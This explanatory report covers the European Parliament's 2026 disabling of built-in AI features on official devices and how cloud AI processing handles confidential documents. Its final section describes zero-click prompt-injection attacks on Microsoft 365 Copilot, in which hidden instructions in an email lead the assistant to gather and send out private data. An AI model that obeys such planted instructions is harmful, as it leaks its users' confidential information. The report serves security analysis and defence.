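# The European Parliament's switch-off of built-in AI features on official devices, February 2026

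## What did the European Parliament switch off, and why?

On Monday 16 February 2026, the European Parliament's IT service emailed members that it had disabled the AI features built into their official devices. Some of those features send data to outside companies' servers, and the IT service did not yet know how much. The news organisation Politico saw the email and reported it first. Almost everything the public knows about the switch-off comes from the passages Politico quoted, which other outlets reprinted, often with their own additions, so it is important to distinguish the email's wording from the journalists'.

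The European Parliament is the European Union's directly elected chamber. Its 720 members (MEPs) amend and vote on EU laws, mostly together with the national governments. In the week before the email, they voted on a support loan for Ukraine and a safeguard clause for the trade agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur, according to *Plenary round-up* (Ferguson and Sochacka, 2026). About 2,100 of the Parliament's staff, around 20 percent, use some AI tool every day, according to *Saját AI-platformot kap az Európai Parlament*, a Hungarian article published by PCWPlus in July 2026. That would put the total staff near 10,500.

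The IT service is the Parliament's technical department and includes the support desk that wrote to members. The devices it looks after carry sensitive material, including draft legislation, confidential correspondence and internal deliberations, according to The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026). Much of this eventually becomes public, but it could still do harm if a rival group read an amendment a week early or if a constituent's letter about an immigration case got out.

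A built-in AI feature is an AI function that comes with a device's operating system or standard apps, such as a tool for rewriting a paragraph or summarizing a web page. With on-device processing, the phone, tablet or laptop runs the AI model itself, so the text need not leave the device. With cloud processing, the device sends the text to a company's servers, which run the model and return the result. The company that runs the servers or the model is the service provider. A single feature can use both kinds of processing, and the user may see no difference between them.

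### The email

Cyber Daily's *EU Parliament prohibits AI features on lawmaker devices to mitigate cyber risk* (2026) has the fullest quotation from the Parliament's IT service. The IT service wrote that some of the built-in features "use cloud services to carry out tasks that could be handled locally", which moves data off the device. The features were also changing and reaching more devices, and the IT service was still assessing "the full extent of data shared with service providers". It thought it "safer to keep such features disabled" until it had finished that assessment.

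That argument is narrow. It makes one factual claim about the software, with a mild complaint that the feature sends text off the device for work the device could do itself. In the rest, the IT service admits what it does not know. It does not allege a leak or accuse a particular company of misusing data in any passage that news outlets have quoted. The OECD's *European Parliament Disables AI Functions on Lawmakers' Devices Over Security Concerns* (2026), an entry in the intergovernmental body's AI incident monitor, accordingly classes the episode as a "hazard", meaning a plausible future harm, and reports no actual damage. The entry carries little authority, since an AI system wrote it and the OECD does not present it as an official view.

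Many reports lead with the stronger-sounding claim that the IT service could not guarantee the security of the data. Cyber Daily and TechRadar's *EU Parliament bans AI use on government work devices as security fears* both include it, and TechRadar credits an internal memo that Politico had cited. Neither puts the claim in quotation marks. It is a paraphrase, though it fits the quoted passages and probably reflects something the IT service wrote or told Politico. Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears* changes the claim, reporting that the service could not guarantee where the data might end up.

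Computing also quotes the email's second sentence without the words "and become available on more devices", and doesn't mark the omission. Cyber Daily and Neowin's *EU Parliament bans AI use on government work devices* both include them. The omitted words matter because manufacturers add AI functions through software updates, sometimes to devices that an organisation bought years earlier. The IT service was therefore trying to assess a growing set of features, and an inventory of a tablet's features made in February might be out of date by June.

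Some checking took place before the email went out. CADE's *European Parliament disables AI features on lawmakers’ tablets over data security concerns* traces the decision to recommendations from the Parliament's cybersecurity and data protection teams.

*European Parliament Has Disabled AI On MPs' Tablets*, the Belarusian site Charter 97's summary of a report by the news outlet Euractiv, likewise mentions a review by cybersecurity and privacy experts. So the IT service seems to have established that data leaves the device, and then acted without waiting to find out how much leaves or what the providers do with it.

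### What went off and what stayed on

Cyber Daily reports that the Parliament switched off writing assistants, summarising tools, webpage summarisers and "enhanced virtual assistants". No report explains what "enhanced" means, but it presumably distinguishes newer assistants, which run on large language models and can work with a user's messages and files, from older voice assistants that do things like set timers.

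It is unclear where the list came from. Cyber Daily attributes it to an EU official, while CADE and Digital Watch's *Parliament halts built-in AI tools on tablets and other devices over data* attribute a similar list to the email itself. An official talking to a reporter may only be giving examples, whereas a list in a notice to members would be closer to complete. Cyber Daily is more specific about who was speaking, so it is safer to treat the four categories as an official's description than as the email's wording.

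Email, calendars, documents and other everyday apps kept working, but it is less clear whether the AI functions inside them did. According to ITdaily's *European Parliament blocks AI tools on staff mobile devices*, the measure covers AI that manufacturers build into the devices, and staff may still use AI that is part of an email or calendar app. The other reports state only that the apps kept working, which could be true even if a mail app lost its summary button. This matters because a summary button processes the correspondence that the IT service wanted to protect. The published passages of the email do not settle whether ITdaily's reading is correct.

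Reports also disagree about whether the decision affected chatbots. Digital Watch wrote that third-party apps remained available, but a second item, *AI features disabled on MEP tablets amid European Parliament security concerns*, described them as "mostly unaffected". SC Media's *EU Parliament restricts AI tool use over cybersecurity concerns*, relaying the technology site TechCrunch, says the decision affects Claude, Copilot and ChatGPT. Claude and ChatGPT are ordinarily services that users choose to open, so a measure against built-in features would not obviously affect them. Copilot is harder to classify because Microsoft offers it both as a separate chatbot and as part of Windows and its office programs.

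The IT service changed what the devices can do, and no quoted passage forbids an MEP to use AI, so the headlines in TechRadar and Neowin overstate the change when they call it a ban on AI use. The Parliament went further in 2023, when it banned TikTok from staff devices. It also continued to pursue AI after the switch-off. By July 2026 it was building its own platform, EPGenAI Hub, to give MEPs access to models from four companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs*).

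### When the measure would end

According to the email, the features will stay off until the IT service has clarified what data they share, but it gives no date for turning them back on. Computing reports that officials called the restrictions temporary, and that the assessment also covers whether the device could do all of the processing itself. TechRadar says the Parliament might re-enable some of the tools.

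Read literally, the condition requires only that the IT service know the facts, which could support either turning a feature on or leaving it off. Suppose the IT service finds that a summary tool sends the whole of every document to a provider, which keeps a copy for thirty days. That finding would meet the condition but strengthen the case for leaving the tool off. Presumably the IT service meant that it would decide feature by feature once it had the facts, but no report gives the standard that a feature would have to meet.

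### Advice for private devices

The IT service does not control the phones that members buy for themselves, so there it could only give advice. It asked them to "consider applying similar precautions", in the words that TechRadar quotes, especially, Neowin adds, if they use those devices for work. The Next Web and Digital Watch fill in the details. Members should:

- review the AI settings on their own phones and tablets and turn off features they do not need;
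- keep work emails and internal documents away from AI tools that scan or analyse content;
- be careful with third-party AI apps, and limit the access to data that such apps get.

TechRadar adds a warning against giving sensitive information to AI chatbots.

This part of the email drew less attention than the switch-off, though it may concern the larger risk. The switch-off does not cover a draft that an MEP forwards to a private phone. Whether an AI feature reads the draft there depends on settings the MEP may never have opened. Following the advice is voluntary, and no report gives the number of members who did so.

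### What the Parliament would not disclose

The Parliament declined to tell Politico which features its IT service had disabled or which operating systems the devices run, citing the "sensitive nature" of such measures. The Next Web reports that the Parliament also would not name the manufacturers. According to Neowin and others, its press service said only that the Parliament "constantly monitors" threats and quickly takes the measures it needs.

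The refusal has some merit, since an attacker who knows the make of a target's tablet, its operating system and its settings has less work to do. But it also makes the decision harder to judge from outside. Apple, Google, Samsung and Microsoft all ship built-in AI features, and they do not all divide the work between device and server in the same way. Without the name of the system, an outsider cannot tell whether the IT service switched off tools that sent most of their input to a server or tools that did so only occasionally.

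The reports also omit the number of devices and how long the features had been running before 16 February. The length of time matters more, because the IT service's change of settings could not affect any text that the features had already sent to a provider.

### Tablets, phones or laptops?

Reports differ even on which kinds of device were affected. Some, such as Cyber Security News' *EU Parliament Blocks AI features on Corporate Devices Over Cybersecurity Concerns*, include phones.

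| Outlet | Devices it names | Original report it credits |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Daily | Tablets | Politico |
| Cyber Security News | Tablets and phones | Politico |
| ITdaily | Tablets and phones | Politico |
| Computing | Laptops, tablets and other equipment | Politico |
| The Next Web | Tablets and smartphones | None |
| Charter 97 | Tablets | Euractiv |
| CADE | Tablets | None |
| Digital Watch | Tablets | None |

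Counting outlets helps little here because the eight accounts are not all independent. Four credit Politico, and three credit no earlier report. Every version includes tablets, so they are as certain as anything in this story. Phones are likely, since ITdaily and Cyber Security News, which both credit Politico, include them, though Cyber Daily also credits Politico and mentions only tablets. None of these outlets quotes the email on the kind of device. Only Computing mentions laptops, and it also trimmed the quotation, so that claim deserves less weight. It would be the most consequential if true, since people tend to write long documents on laptops.

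The reports also differ on who received the notice. Cyber Daily reports that the Parliament wrote to its members, Neowin reports that it wrote to members and their staff, and Computing describes an email to staff. A single notice to everyone with an official device would explain all three accounts.

### Did the email mention the United States?

The coverage could easily give the impression that the Parliament acted to keep its papers away from the American government. CybersecAsia's *EU Parliament mandates disablement of AI features on devices of lawmakers* (2026) lists "foreign-surveillance concerns" as a reason in its opening summary. SC Media, again following TechCrunch, warns that US authorities could access data that users upload to the chatbots. Digital Watch mentions the Cloud Act, an American law on access to data that American companies hold, and Computing describes recent demands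 by the US Department of Homeland Security for information from technology companies.

The passages these outlets quote from the email do not mention the United States, American law or any foreign government. The IT service wrote of "cloud services" and "service providers", and its reasoning would apply equally to a European company with servers in Frankfurt. Journalists added the American context. TechRadar asks whether a wish to depend less on American technology companies might also have played a part, but offers no evidence that it did. Computing says officials also worried that providers might use uploaded material to improve their models, but it does not quote the email for that either.

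The context may still be relevant, since many of the large AI providers are American and the IT service could have considered American law without mentioning it in writing. But none of these reports establishes that data from the Parliament's devices went to servers in the United States. That would depend on whose features the devices ran and where the provider processed the requests, and the Parliament has not named the features.

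## Where does a document go when a built-in AI feature processes it?

Suppose an MEP receives a confidential email from a colleague, listing the amendments their group would give up in a negotiation, and taps "Summarise" on her tablet. The email is already on the Parliament's mail server and on the tablet. The summary tool may create another copy, which can go to a model on the tablet, to the tablet maker's servers, or to a third company's model. Computing's paraphrase of the IT service's email mentions summarising emails and drafting documents as tasks that use the cloud. The Parliament has not named its systems, so the products below only illustrate how such features work, and its devices may have run none of them.

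### A model on the tablet

With on-device processing, the mail app passes the message to a language model in the tablet's memory. Phi Silica, a small model for Windows PCs, works this way. Microsoft states in its documentation that prompts and answers do not go to the company or anyone else while the model runs. The MEP sees a summary, usually with no sign of where it was produced. She could test this crudely by turning on flight mode before requesting a new summary. If one still appears, the tablet must have produced it.

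Anyone who can unlock the tablet, and any program with enough access, can still read the email, and there may now be more for them to find. Chung and Badhe (2026) argue in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* that local processing determines only where the computation happens. An assistant can still combine an email with calendar entries and drafts, and it can keep summaries, search indexes or inferred facts after the task ends. If the MEP deletes the email, a summary of it might remain on the tablet. Chung and Badhe, who both work for Google, relied on public documentation and did not test any devices, so their paper is more useful as a list of things to check than as evidence that a particular product has these problems.

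### Why makers use the cloud at all

The main reason is memory. A language model consists largely of numbers, called parameters, and a device has to hold them in memory to run the model at a usable speed. To find the space they need, multiply the number of parameters by the bits each one takes up, then divide by eight to get bytes. For a model with 3 billion parameters at 4 bits each:

3 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.5 billion bytes, or about 1.5 GB

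A model with 400 billion parameters, compressed to the same degree, needs about 200 GB of memory. Recent phones and tablets mostly have 8 to 16 GB, which the operating system and open apps share, so the large model is far too big for them. The small model fits comfortably only because developers compress it, which makes it somewhat less accurate. At 16 bits per parameter, a common format before compression, it would take up 6 GB.

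These sizes are realistic. *Evaluating Apple Intelligence's Writing Tools for Privacy* (2025) puts Apple's on-device model at about 3 billion parameters. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* cites a Bloomberg report that Apple's largest cloud model derives from a version of Google's Gemini with about 1.2 trillion parameters, which would take up 600 GB at 4 bits per parameter.

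Speed matters too, because a standard model reads through all its parameters for every word, or piece of a word, that it writes. At 20 pieces a second, the 1.5 GB model has to move 30 GB of data per second, which a good phone can manage. The 200 GB model would have to move 4,000 GB per second, which takes several data-centre chips. Many large models use only some of their parameters at each step, which makes them faster but no smaller.

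Long documents and texts in less common languages are also more likely to be processed in the cloud. Microsoft warns that Phi Silica can take in only a fixed amount of text and may lose the earlier parts of a long prompt. One email should fit, but a committee report with several hundred amendments might not. Google says in *Private AI Compute*, its announcement of a cloud system for Pixel phones, that the system lets its Recorder app summarise transcripts in more languages. That could matter in a parliament with 24 official languages, where the same feature might process an English text on the device but send a Maltese one to the cloud.

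### The device maker's servers

If the tablet uses its maker's servers, it encrypts the email and sends it with an instruction to summarise it. The encryption protects the text on the way, for example from someone who controls the hotel Wi-Fi. The server then has to decrypt the email before the model can summarise it. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are many orders of magnitude too slow for AI, according to *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a review of Google's system by the security firm NCC Group. So the email is in readable form on someone else's hardware, at least briefly. Whether the company's staff can access it, and whether a copy remains, depends on how the company has built and run the system.

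When a user asks an AI feature about an email, more than that email may leave the tablet. Microsoft says that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office programs, combines language models with the emails, chats and documents the user has permission to open. A question about one message could therefore draw in passages from others.

Makers differ over what they keep. Apple's privacy page of September 2026 says that its Private Cloud Compute servers do not retain the request or the result, though Apple may record the approximate size of both, which feature the user chose and how long the job took. Samsung promises less in *Data processing for Galaxy AI*, an October 2025 page for administrators. It says that on-device features do not use customers' data to train models, but that features with cloud processing "may be used for model training". That sentence is loosely worded and does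 not specify which features. An organisation with confidential papers would have to assume that summaries are included.

The MEP would probably not notice any of this. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, found that Apple's software decides in the background whether to use the cloud and does not tell the user, and they found no setting that restricts it to local models. heise online's *After Gemini-Siri Deal* (February 2026) also reported that users do not see the split between local and cloud processing. Apple offers a log of the requests that leave the device, but the user has to turn it on and can read it only after the text has been sent.

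### A third company's model

Some features pass the text on to another company. In December 2025, Apple described an optional ChatGPT extension that could receive requests from Siri, Writing Tools and Visual Intelligence. Apple's own models would ordinarily have handled the MEP's summary, but if she had enabled the extension and chosen ChatGPT, OpenAI would have received the text. According to *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024), OpenAI may log a signed-in user's requests and train on them if the account settings allow it, even where Apple's own policies would not. If she had not signed in, Apple's stricter terms would have applied.

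With Microsoft's Copilot, the administrator may make this choice instead of the user. Copilot normally runs OpenAI's models on servers that Microsoft operates. In January 2026, Microsoft added Anthropic as a subprocessor, a company that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf. It left Anthropic's models off by default in the EU because they weren't covered by the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to process European customers' data within Europe. An on-screen indicator shows when an Anthropic model is in use.

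The defaults and subprocessors then changed, so an IT department that had mapped where documents went in February would have needed to start again by August. Microsoft introduced a separate setting that lets Copilot use Anthropic's models in Excel and PowerPoint, with Word to follow in summer 2026. It is on by default for EU customers who joined after 25 March 2026, although the processing still happens outside the Data Boundary. *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot's Risk Profile* (Berry, 2026) reports that OpenAI also became a subprocessor. Since July, OpenAI's own servers have been able to handle requests from eligible commercial customers. This route stays inside the Data Boundary, but Berry found it unclear how users would tell OpenAI's servers from Microsoft's.

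Apple has also made it harder to say where its own cloud ends. It announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (June 2026) that it would run some of its most demanding AI tasks in Google's data centres, on software that Apple controls. InfoQ (2026) noted that the companies had not disclosed which Google Cloud regions they would use. A month later, 9to5Mac's *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (2026) reported that some Apple apps now ask permission before they send data to Google Cloud, and linked the prompt to this expansion. But Cult of Mac says the prompt covers a few generative features on Google's servers and has nothing to do with Private Cloud Compute. Since two specialist outlets interpret the same prompt differently, an MEP can't reasonably be expected to know what she is agreeing to.

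### How the four makers divide the work

The makers' documents and the measurements by Dittmar and colleagues give this rough division:

| Maker | On the device | On servers | What the user can see or set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Proofreading, rewriting and automatic email previews (macOS 15.4); ranking of notifications | Email summaries on request and suggested replies (macOS 15.4); image generation (September 2026) | A log of outgoing requests, if switched on beforehand |
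| Google (Pixel) | Tasks for the small Gemini Nano model | Some Magic Cue suggestions; Recorder summaries in more languages | Entries in the phone's network log |
| Samsung | Translation, suggested messages | Summaries, automatic formatting, image editing | A switch for on-device processing only |
| Microsoft | Summaries and rewriting with Phi Silica | Microsoft 365 Copilot | An indicator for Anthropic's models |

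A feature's name is a poor guide to whether it runs on the device or in the cloud. Samsung's *How to Tell On-Device and Cloud Galaxy AI Features Apart*, from July 2026, lists summaries among the cloud functions, but Microsoft says that the Click to Do tool in Windows summarises selected text locally. Apple has used both local and cloud processing for summaries within one mail app.

Android Central's *Every Android flagship should steal this AI feature* found no equivalent of Samsung's switch on the Pixel 9 or the iPhone 16. The article also pointed out that the switch covers only Samsung's own AI, so Google's Gemini on the same phone can still use the cloud.

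Software updates also change which features run on the device and which use servers. Dittmar and colleagues recorded Apple's image generation as local on macOS 15.4, but according to Apple's September 2026 page, Image Playground sends the user's description to Apple's servers. This supports the IT service's remark that the features were still changing.

### How a private cloud tries to keep its operator out

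Apple and Google have both built systems that should let their servers process a text without letting their employees read it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced the company's system in 2024, sets the standard high: the data must never be available to Apple's staff, even during processing, and must leave no trace afterwards. As Dittmar and colleagues describe the process, the MEP's email would travel like this:

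1. The tablet identifies itself to an Apple service, which checks that it may use the system and issues a long-lived token. Apple signs the token "blind", using a cryptographic method that stops it from later matching the token to the person.
2. The tablet exchanges proof of that token for a batch of one-time tokens. This traffic passes through a relay that another company runs, so Apple does not see the tablet's internet address.
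3. The tablet checks the server's attestation, a signed statement of exactly which software the server is running. It accepts only software that Apple has approved.
4. The tablet encrypts the email for that server and sends it through the relay with a one-time token. The relay knows the address but cannot read the email.
5. The server decrypts the email, runs the model and returns the summary. Its software should then delete the text.

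The relay protects an MEP less than it protects most people. It hides where the email came from, but the email itself probably contains her name, her colleague's name and the number of the file they are working on. Her protection therefore depends mostly on the last step. Dittmar and colleagues note that no cryptography can force a server to delete data it has processed, so the software has to delete it. The attestation matters because it ties the promise of deletion to a particular program that outsiders can examine.

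Google's Private AI Compute works similarly. The phone opens an encrypted connection to a server running inside an enclave, a walled-off part of a processor that even the machine's administrator should not be able to see into. That server passes the request to Google's AI chips, and another server filters the answer before it goes back. A central system called Borg Prime checks each server's attestation before authorising it to take part. The Hacker News (2025) lists further barriers, including memory encryption and a ban on command-line access to the machines with the AI chips.

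Anderson and colleagues concluded that the design gives strong protection against a rogue employee but cannot protect users against Google itself, which designs the chips and controls Borg Prime. User data could reach outsiders if Google, "as a whole organization, decides to do so". They consider this unavoidable because whoever builds the hardware can always add a way to extract data. The same reasoning applies to Apple's own servers. The distinction matters to a parliament because a company might release data under a legal order as well as by choice.

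### What outsiders can check

Apple publishes the compiled programs that its servers run, part of their source code, and a test environment where researchers can run the same software. That is far more than most cloud services offer. But outsiders cannot rebuild the programs from source and compare them with the published versions, so they have to reverse-engineer the compiled programs.

Dittmar and colleagues did this for the part that runs on Apple's devices, then tested how the servers responded. They found that the devices use the published protocol, with some deviations. The servers accepted "one-time" tokens two to five times and skipped a signature check that appears in the published code. Each one-time token also carried a value that could link it to the device's long-lived token, which would reveal that several requests came from the same device. Only the server that handles the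 request receives everything needed to make this link. These flaws show that the running system differs from its documentation, but none would let a stranger read the MEP's email. Apple acknowledged the reports and clarified the documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks.

Apple also commissions Ernst & Young to audit how Apple sets up and protects the servers. Apple says the auditor did not evaluate the performance or integrity of the AI services. Chung and Badhe point out that attestation can prove which program handled an email, but not that the tablet sent only what the task needed.

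By November 2025, Google had opened less of its system to outside inspection. It had published digital fingerprints of its server programs, which outsiders can use to confirm that a program is the listed one, but not to learn what it does. It planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence later. The NCC Group review, which Google paid for, took 100 person-days and did not cover the phone apps or the underlying enclave platform. Its most notable finding was that an attacker might identify some users from the timing of traffic through the relay. The reviewers rated this as hard to exploit, and Google replied that the volume of other users' traffic makes it difficult.

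The version of Apple's system in Google's data centres was harder to judge when Apple announced it. Apple promised researchers the same level of access, but said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

### What researchers saw in the traffic

Documentation describes what a system should send, but checking what it actually sends requires intercepting its traffic. In *AppleStorm*, Magid (2025) did this for Siri, Apple's voice assistant, on a Mac with Apple Intelligence turned on. Magid works for Lumia Security, which sells tools for monitoring companies' use of AI and so has a commercial interest in finding problems, but his method is easy to follow. He routed Siri's traffic through a program that can decrypt and display it. Some connections failed because they accept only particular security certificates, so he used a second tool to disable that check.

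Simple prompts, such as a request for the time, produced no traffic. When asked about the weather, Siri sent Apple the user's precise location and a list of the weather apps on the Mac, including one inside a Windows virtual machine. The traffic also included the names of open apps and the title of a confidential document in the note-taking app Notion.

The most serious finding was that when Magid asked Siri to send a WhatsApp message, it sent Apple the text and the recipient's phone number, even after he had turned off the setting that lets Siri learn from WhatsApp. When he blocked the connection to Apple's servers, the message still reached WhatsApp, so the Mac had evidently identified the app, the recipient and the wording by itself. The data sent to Apple went to Siri's older servers, which are outside Private Cloud Compute and come under a different privacy policy. CyberScoop's *Research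 reveals possible privacy gaps in Apple Intelligence’s data handling* (2025) says at one point that the messages went through Private Cloud Compute, but Magid clearly reports that they did not.

Magid reported the problem in February 2025. By his account, Apple acknowledged it in March and said it would work on a fix. In July, Apple told him the problem was not a privacy issue with Apple Intelligence and attributed it to the way other companies' apps use SiriKit, Apple's toolkit for connecting them to Siri. Apple told CyberScoop that it "respectfully disagrees" with the research and pointed to its Siri privacy policies.

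Apple has a point about the location data, which its *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* discloses. Its explanation for the messages is weaker, because Magid saw the same behaviour with iMessage, Apple's own service, and with a test app he built from Apple's instructions.

His tests do not cover the MEP's summary, because he dictated messages to Siri instead of using the mail app. Dittmar and colleagues later ran tests closer to the MEP's case. They traced which programs on a Mac handled each request, then confirmed that an iPhone used the same underlying software. On macOS 15.4, Apple's Mail app wrote the short inbox previews locally but sent an email to Private Cloud Compute when the user pressed "Summarise". They also write that all of a user's emails go to the cloud once Apple Intelligence is on, but their own table, which is more specific evidence, shows that the previews were written locally.

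*Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025) examined ten popular AI browser assistants and found that nine generated their answers on servers. Some collected the full content of the page, and one, Merlin, also collected what users had typed into forms, including a social security number. Browser add-ons may protect data less well than a device maker's built-in features, so the findings do not apply directly to those features. They do suggest that an MEP who uses AI to shorten a paragraph on an internal website could send out more than that paragraph.

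### Could the tablet have done the work itself?

The IT service complained that some features send data out for tasks the device could handle. Magid's WhatsApp test supports this most clearly. Apple normally received a copy of the message, but the message still went through with Apple's servers blocked, with no difference that the user could notice.

Where a document goes to be summarised depends on the device and the length of the text. Apple's previews show that a device can condense an email, but they are very short, and a fuller summary may need a larger model. Microsoft's *Phi Silica, small but mighty on-device SLM* (2024) provides better evidence. Published more than a year before the switch-off, it describes local rewriting and summarising in Word and Outlook on the company's newer Copilot+ PCs. So the claim was true of a short email on a recent Copilot+ laptop. How much quality the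 user loses is less clear. Dittmar and colleagues measured the accuracy of Apple's server model but did not run the same tests on the local one.

The claim is weaker for older devices, which may lack the memory or a suitable chip, and for heavier work such as drafting a speech from a dozen long documents. A maker may also not offer a local version. 9to5Google found that summaries on Samsung phones rely heavily on online processing and that some features disappear when the user allows only on-device processing. It also reported that Samsung says it uses the cloud partly for faster results. An IT department with such phones could not have kept the summaries local, even if the hardware could produce them.

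## What can go wrong when an AI assistant handles confidential papers?

An AI assistant can expose a confidential paper in four ways:

- The service provider keeps the text or trains its models on it.
- Someone breaks into the provider's systems and takes the text.
- The assistant reads or reveals material that its permissions should exclude.
- An outsider hides instructions in a message or web page, and the assistant follows them and passes data on. This is prompt injection.

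On-device processing protects well against a provider retaining too much data or being hacked, because the provider never receives the text. It protects much less against faulty permissions and prompt injection, which account for most of the documented cases below.

No outlet has reported a leak through a built-in AI feature at the European Parliament. The cases in this section come from other organisations or from researchers' tests, and most concern Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot attracts more researchers because it is popular and can read a whole organisation's mail, so the number of cases doesn't show that it is less safe than its rivals. The Parliament has not said whether its devices ran Copilot.

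### Copilot and the confidential label

On 18 February 2026, two days after the Parliament's IT service wrote to members, the technology site Bleeping Computer reported a fault in Copilot Chat, according to CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails*. The assistant had been summarising emails labelled confidential.

Organisations use such labels with data loss prevention policies, which are rules about where sensitive material may go. Together, they should keep a protected email out of the material Copilot gives its language model. But a "code issue" let Copilot pick up labelled items from the Sent Items and Drafts folders, according to a Microsoft notice quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. The fault did not affect inboxes, but TechRadar presumes that Copilot could read whole threads in the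 two folders, including incoming messages. That would matter for an MEP, because her reply to a confidential email often includes the original.

Customers noticed the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft began fixing it in stages on 10 February, according to Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization*. CPO Magazine warns that the fault may have affected confidential emails from before 20 February. The magazine could not establish when the fault began, though Microsoft had been rolling out Copilot Chat to business customers since September 2025.

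The number of affected customers is also unclear. GMX's *Microsoft acknowledges its AI-powered workplace assistant mistakenly accessed and summarised confidential emails* doesn't give one, but it reports that Microsoft deployed the fix worldwide. Microsoft's notice appeared on a support dashboard for health service workers in England. The health service told the BBC that the emails had stayed with the people who wrote them and that the fault had exposed no patient information.

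Microsoft said in its defence that nobody gained access to information they were not already allowed to see. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* accepts this but calls it beside the point, because the policies governed what the AI could process, whatever the user's clearance. TechRepublic has the better argument. The fault probably didn't show any paper to an unauthorised person, but an organisation that relied on labels to keep its most sensitive emails away from an AI model had no protection in those two folders.

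On-device processing would not have prevented this, because a model on the MEP's laptop with the same search error would have summarised the same emails. The text would have stayed on the laptop at first, but she could then have pasted the summary into a message to her whole group. She might not have realised that one sentence came from a confidential email, since a summary does not necessarily keep its sources' confidentiality labels.

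Labels are even weaker if the only safeguard is an instruction to the model. Melissa Ruzzi of the security company AppOmni points out in CPO Magazine that a language model can respond differently to identical input, so it may not always follow a label that a user includes in a chat. Microsoft could correct the February fault because it was an error in ordinary code, but guaranteeing that a model will follow an instruction every time is much harder.

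Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told the BBC that such mistakes were unavoidable at the pace companies were releasing AI features. He said organisations would normally switch a feature off until their governance caught up, but hype about AI made that nearly impossible. The Parliament had switched off built-in AI features on its official devices two days before the fault became public.

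The OECD's AI incident monitor classifies the Copilot fault and the Parliament's switch-off differently. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026) calls the fault an "incident" because it violated privacy rights, while the monitor's entry on the switch-off calls it a "hazard". These machine-written labels count for little by themselves, but the reasoning behind them is more useful. The monitor treated unauthorised processing as a harm, even though Microsoft said that no unauthorised person had gained access. By that standard, the Parliament's case would become an incident if the IT service found that a feature had processed papers without permission.

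### Instructions hidden in an email

A language model receives the user's request, the developer's rules and the email it is summarising as one stream of text. It cannot always tell which parts are instructions and which are only material to work on. Adir Gruss, cofounder of the security company Aim Security, compared an assistant with this weakness to "a person that does everything he reads". If an email contains a sentence phrased as a command, the model may obey it.

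Gruss was speaking about EchoLeak, a flaw his company found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, describes it as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning the victim did not have to click anything. The attacker sent an innocent-looking email with hidden instructions for Copilot. When Copilot read the email, it could follow those instructions, collect sensitive data from the user's files and messages, and conceal where the instructions had come from.

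The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft tried to fix it in April 2025 but found related problems in May, and Aim waited for a complete fix before publishing in June. Gruss considered five months very long for such a repair. He thought it took so long partly because the flaw was new, so Microsoft first had to find the right teams and explain the problem to them. Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers.

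According to the programmer Simon Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, the danger arises when a system combines three things: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker may have written, and a way to send data out. An assistant in an MEP's mailbox easily meets the first two conditions. The mailbox holds confidential correspondence and has to accept mail from strangers, because constituents, journalists and lobbyists all write to MEPs. A company could let its assistant read only internal mail, but an MEP who did the same would lose much of the benefit. The assistant's ability to send data out is therefore the most practical of the three to restrict.

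Microsoft has closed several more of these routes in 2026. In June, ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, described a flaw called SearchLeak that could expose emails, stored files and one-time login codes after one click on a crafted link. The link led to a genuine Microsoft domain, so software that screens for suspicious addresses might miss it, and training staff to check the domain before clicking would not have helped much.

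In August the security company Varonis disclosed CoSnitch, a chain of flaws that also used malicious links. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that the attack tampered with the assistant's persistent memory, which carries information between conversations. Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-24301, on its own servers. An advantage of cloud processing is that a company can fix a flaw for all users at once, while a flaw in software on the device may remain until each device installs an update.

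The newest case is ReLeak, a set of three zero-click flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Simonovich (2026) disclosed them in *ReLeak* on 3 December for the network security company Cato Networks. As with EchoLeak, the attack began with instructions hidden in an email that the victim never had to open. The victim only had to make an ordinary request to Copilot, according to Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026). While searching the mailbox for an answer, Copilot would also find the attacker's email and follow its instructions.

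In one of the three attacks, data left through a component that, according to Microsoft's documentation, should have had no outside connection. An IT department that relied on the documentation to assess Copilot would have missed this. The researchers also used AI agents to search for weaknesses and refine the attacks. Attackers can use similar tools, so new flaws may be discovered faster than when Aim spent about three months examining Copilot to find EchoLeak.

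Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft issued fixes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. The last flaw to be fixed thus stayed open for at least 87 days after Cato reported it. EchoLeak took five months to fix, but 87 days is still a long time for an assistant with access to a confidential mailbox. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, writes that the same team had exposed a similar flaw a year earlier, and quotes the team's view that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells security products and so benefits from alarm about such attacks, but Microsoft's fixes support its account of the flaws.

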